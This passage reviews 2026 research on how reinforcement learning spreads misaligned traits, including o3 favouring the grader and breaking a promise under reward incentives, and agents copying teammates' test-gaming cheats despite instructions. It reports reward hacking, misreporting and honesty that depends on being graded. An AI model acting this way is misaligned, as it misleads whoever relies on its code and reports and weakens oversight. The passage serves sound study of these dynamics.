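where Cov(w, z) is the covariance, a measure of how far weight and trait rise together. The transmission term covers changes in the trait itself as training passes it on. Suppose a model misreports its results in 10% of attempts, and higher scores give those attempts a weight of 1.2 instead of 1. The average weight is 1.02 and the covariance is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.018. Ignoring transmission, the share of misreported results rises by 0.018/1.02, to about 11.8%. After 12 such rounds it is about 50%. If the model never misreports, the covariance is zero and the share stays at zero.

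In the study, researchers trained a model on math problems for 20 steps and found that the equation accurately described how features of the model's internal activity changed. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a related framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework is meant to help developers find and remove the pressures that favor misaligned traits.

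Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior that a model already tries. In the experiments in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), an agent could use a familiar key, which usually worked, or switch to a hammer when the evidence favored it. Reinforcement learning usually taught the model to switch at the right time if it had seen enough examples of switching beforehand, but strengthened its habit of using the key if examples were rare. A model could likewise fail to learn a profitable deception if it almost never tries it. But a tactic can spread beyond the situations where it was rewarded. In one run, the agent never tried the hammer under one of the game's rules, yet its probability of switching under that rule rose by 93 percentage points.

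*Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to argue that more diverse training makes a model more likely to learn reward-seeking, which means working out what the grader rewards and doing that. Suppose each successful use of a habit makes it 10% more likely relative to its alternatives, and training includes 100 successes spread evenly over 20 kinds of task. A habit that works in only one kind of task is reinforced five times, which multiplies its odds by about 1.6. Reward-seeking works in every kind, so it can be reinforced all 100 times, which multiplies its odds by almost 14,000. It can therefore overtake the narrow habits even if it starts out very rare. This prediction comes from a toy model, and habits may not be so separate in real training.

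### Training and the wish to please a grader

Reward-seeking is hard to observe because a model that wants to please its grader and a model that wants to help its user usually behave the same way. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated these motives in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what models believed about the grader. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. One copy learned, for example, that the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership prefers single ones, while the other learned the reverse. If each copy then uses the style it believes the grader prefers, it is following the grader rather than the leadership.

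The team applied this method to four stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones did, though the trend was clear in some tests and uncertain in others. When the conflict in the documents was between two other authorities, such as users and leadership, the versions differed much less.

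In a second experiment, a model promised a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but could finish its task only by breaking the promise. The documents described either the grader as rewarding task completion and leadership as wanting honesty, or the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader seemed to reward finishing | Broke the promise when the grader seemed to reward honesty |
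|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

More training made the model's honesty depend more on what it expected to be rewarded. When it believed the grader valued honesty, the late version kept its promise more often than the early one, so training did not make the model less honest in every case. For the fourth premise, this means the same capable model can exploit or cooperate depending on the incentives it expects. A model that behaves well only because it expects a reward may stop when it thinks nobody is grading it.

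Later versions might instead have absorbed the invented documents better, or had more chance to recall them because they reasoned for longer. Højmark and colleagues found that neither explanation accounted for the results. The o3 run had no safety training, so the experiments show what this reward process produced alone and don't show how a finished product behaves. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the coding experiment on versions of Olmo 3, an open model, from before and after reinforcement learning and did not find the effect. Reinforcement learning therefore does not always increase reward-seeking, and Olmo's training may have lacked whatever produced it in o3.

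Rewards can also make models behave better. OpenAI rewarded models for traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios, and their behavior improved on a range of other alignment tests. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model, but found much weaker effects on other models. They suspect that their training data was not good enough for the newer models, which also had less room to improve.

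### Copying instead of discovering

An agent can also pick up an exploitative strategy from a teammate. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems in which one test required a wrong answer. An agent could pass that test only by cheating, for example by writing code that recognized the test and returned the wrong answer. The instructions forbade this and told agents to report any task they could not complete.

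Most of the 17 experiments used gpt-5.6-luna, an OpenAI model. Only 7% of agents running this model cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, which labeled code as accepted if it passed the tests. Of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

When agents copy each other, the average agent's ability to discover a strategy matters less, because only one agent has to find it. If each of 16 agents has a 7% chance of cheating and they decide independently, the chance that at least one cheats is 1 − 0.93^16, or about 69%. The others may then copy it, so a group can adopt a tactic that most of its members would rarely have used alone.

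The agents in this study may have needed permission to cheat more than they needed to be shown how. When Vaid showed lone agents a working cheat without saying where it came from, the number who cheated rose only from 4 to 12 out of 60. Telling agents that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests had a larger effect, even with no cheat to copy. Of the lone agents told this, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and were not told. Most of the agents were evidently able to cheat, so seeing an accepted example seems to have changed their tendency to cheat more than their ability.

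The cheat still spread after it was caught. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record also cheated. Warnings from honest teammates worked better when they came before the cheat was accepted. When the record carried no labels, a warning in the team's chat reduced cheats from 54 to 18 out of 84. After a cheat had been labeled "accepted", 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

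Cheating carried over to some new situations. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a second problem in 70% of cases, even though that problem's record was empty, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. The difference almost disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first one's notes. In networks of 256 agents, where each saw the work of six neighbors, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But when these networks moved on to a second problem, none of the agents cheated.

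These experiments show how deception spreads, not how agents betray their own group, because cheating on a test misleads whoever relies on the code but takes nothing from a teammate. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test.

Models differed greatly in how readily they copied. With one accepted cheat in the record, 96% of gpt-5.6-luna agents cheated, compared with 86% of agents using the older GPT-4.1 and 58% of gpt-5.6-terra agents. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. It understood the fault well enough to describe it, so its honesty was probably not due to a lack of ability. But the ranking of developers may depend on the setting. Vaid cites a 2026 study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.7,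 copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did.
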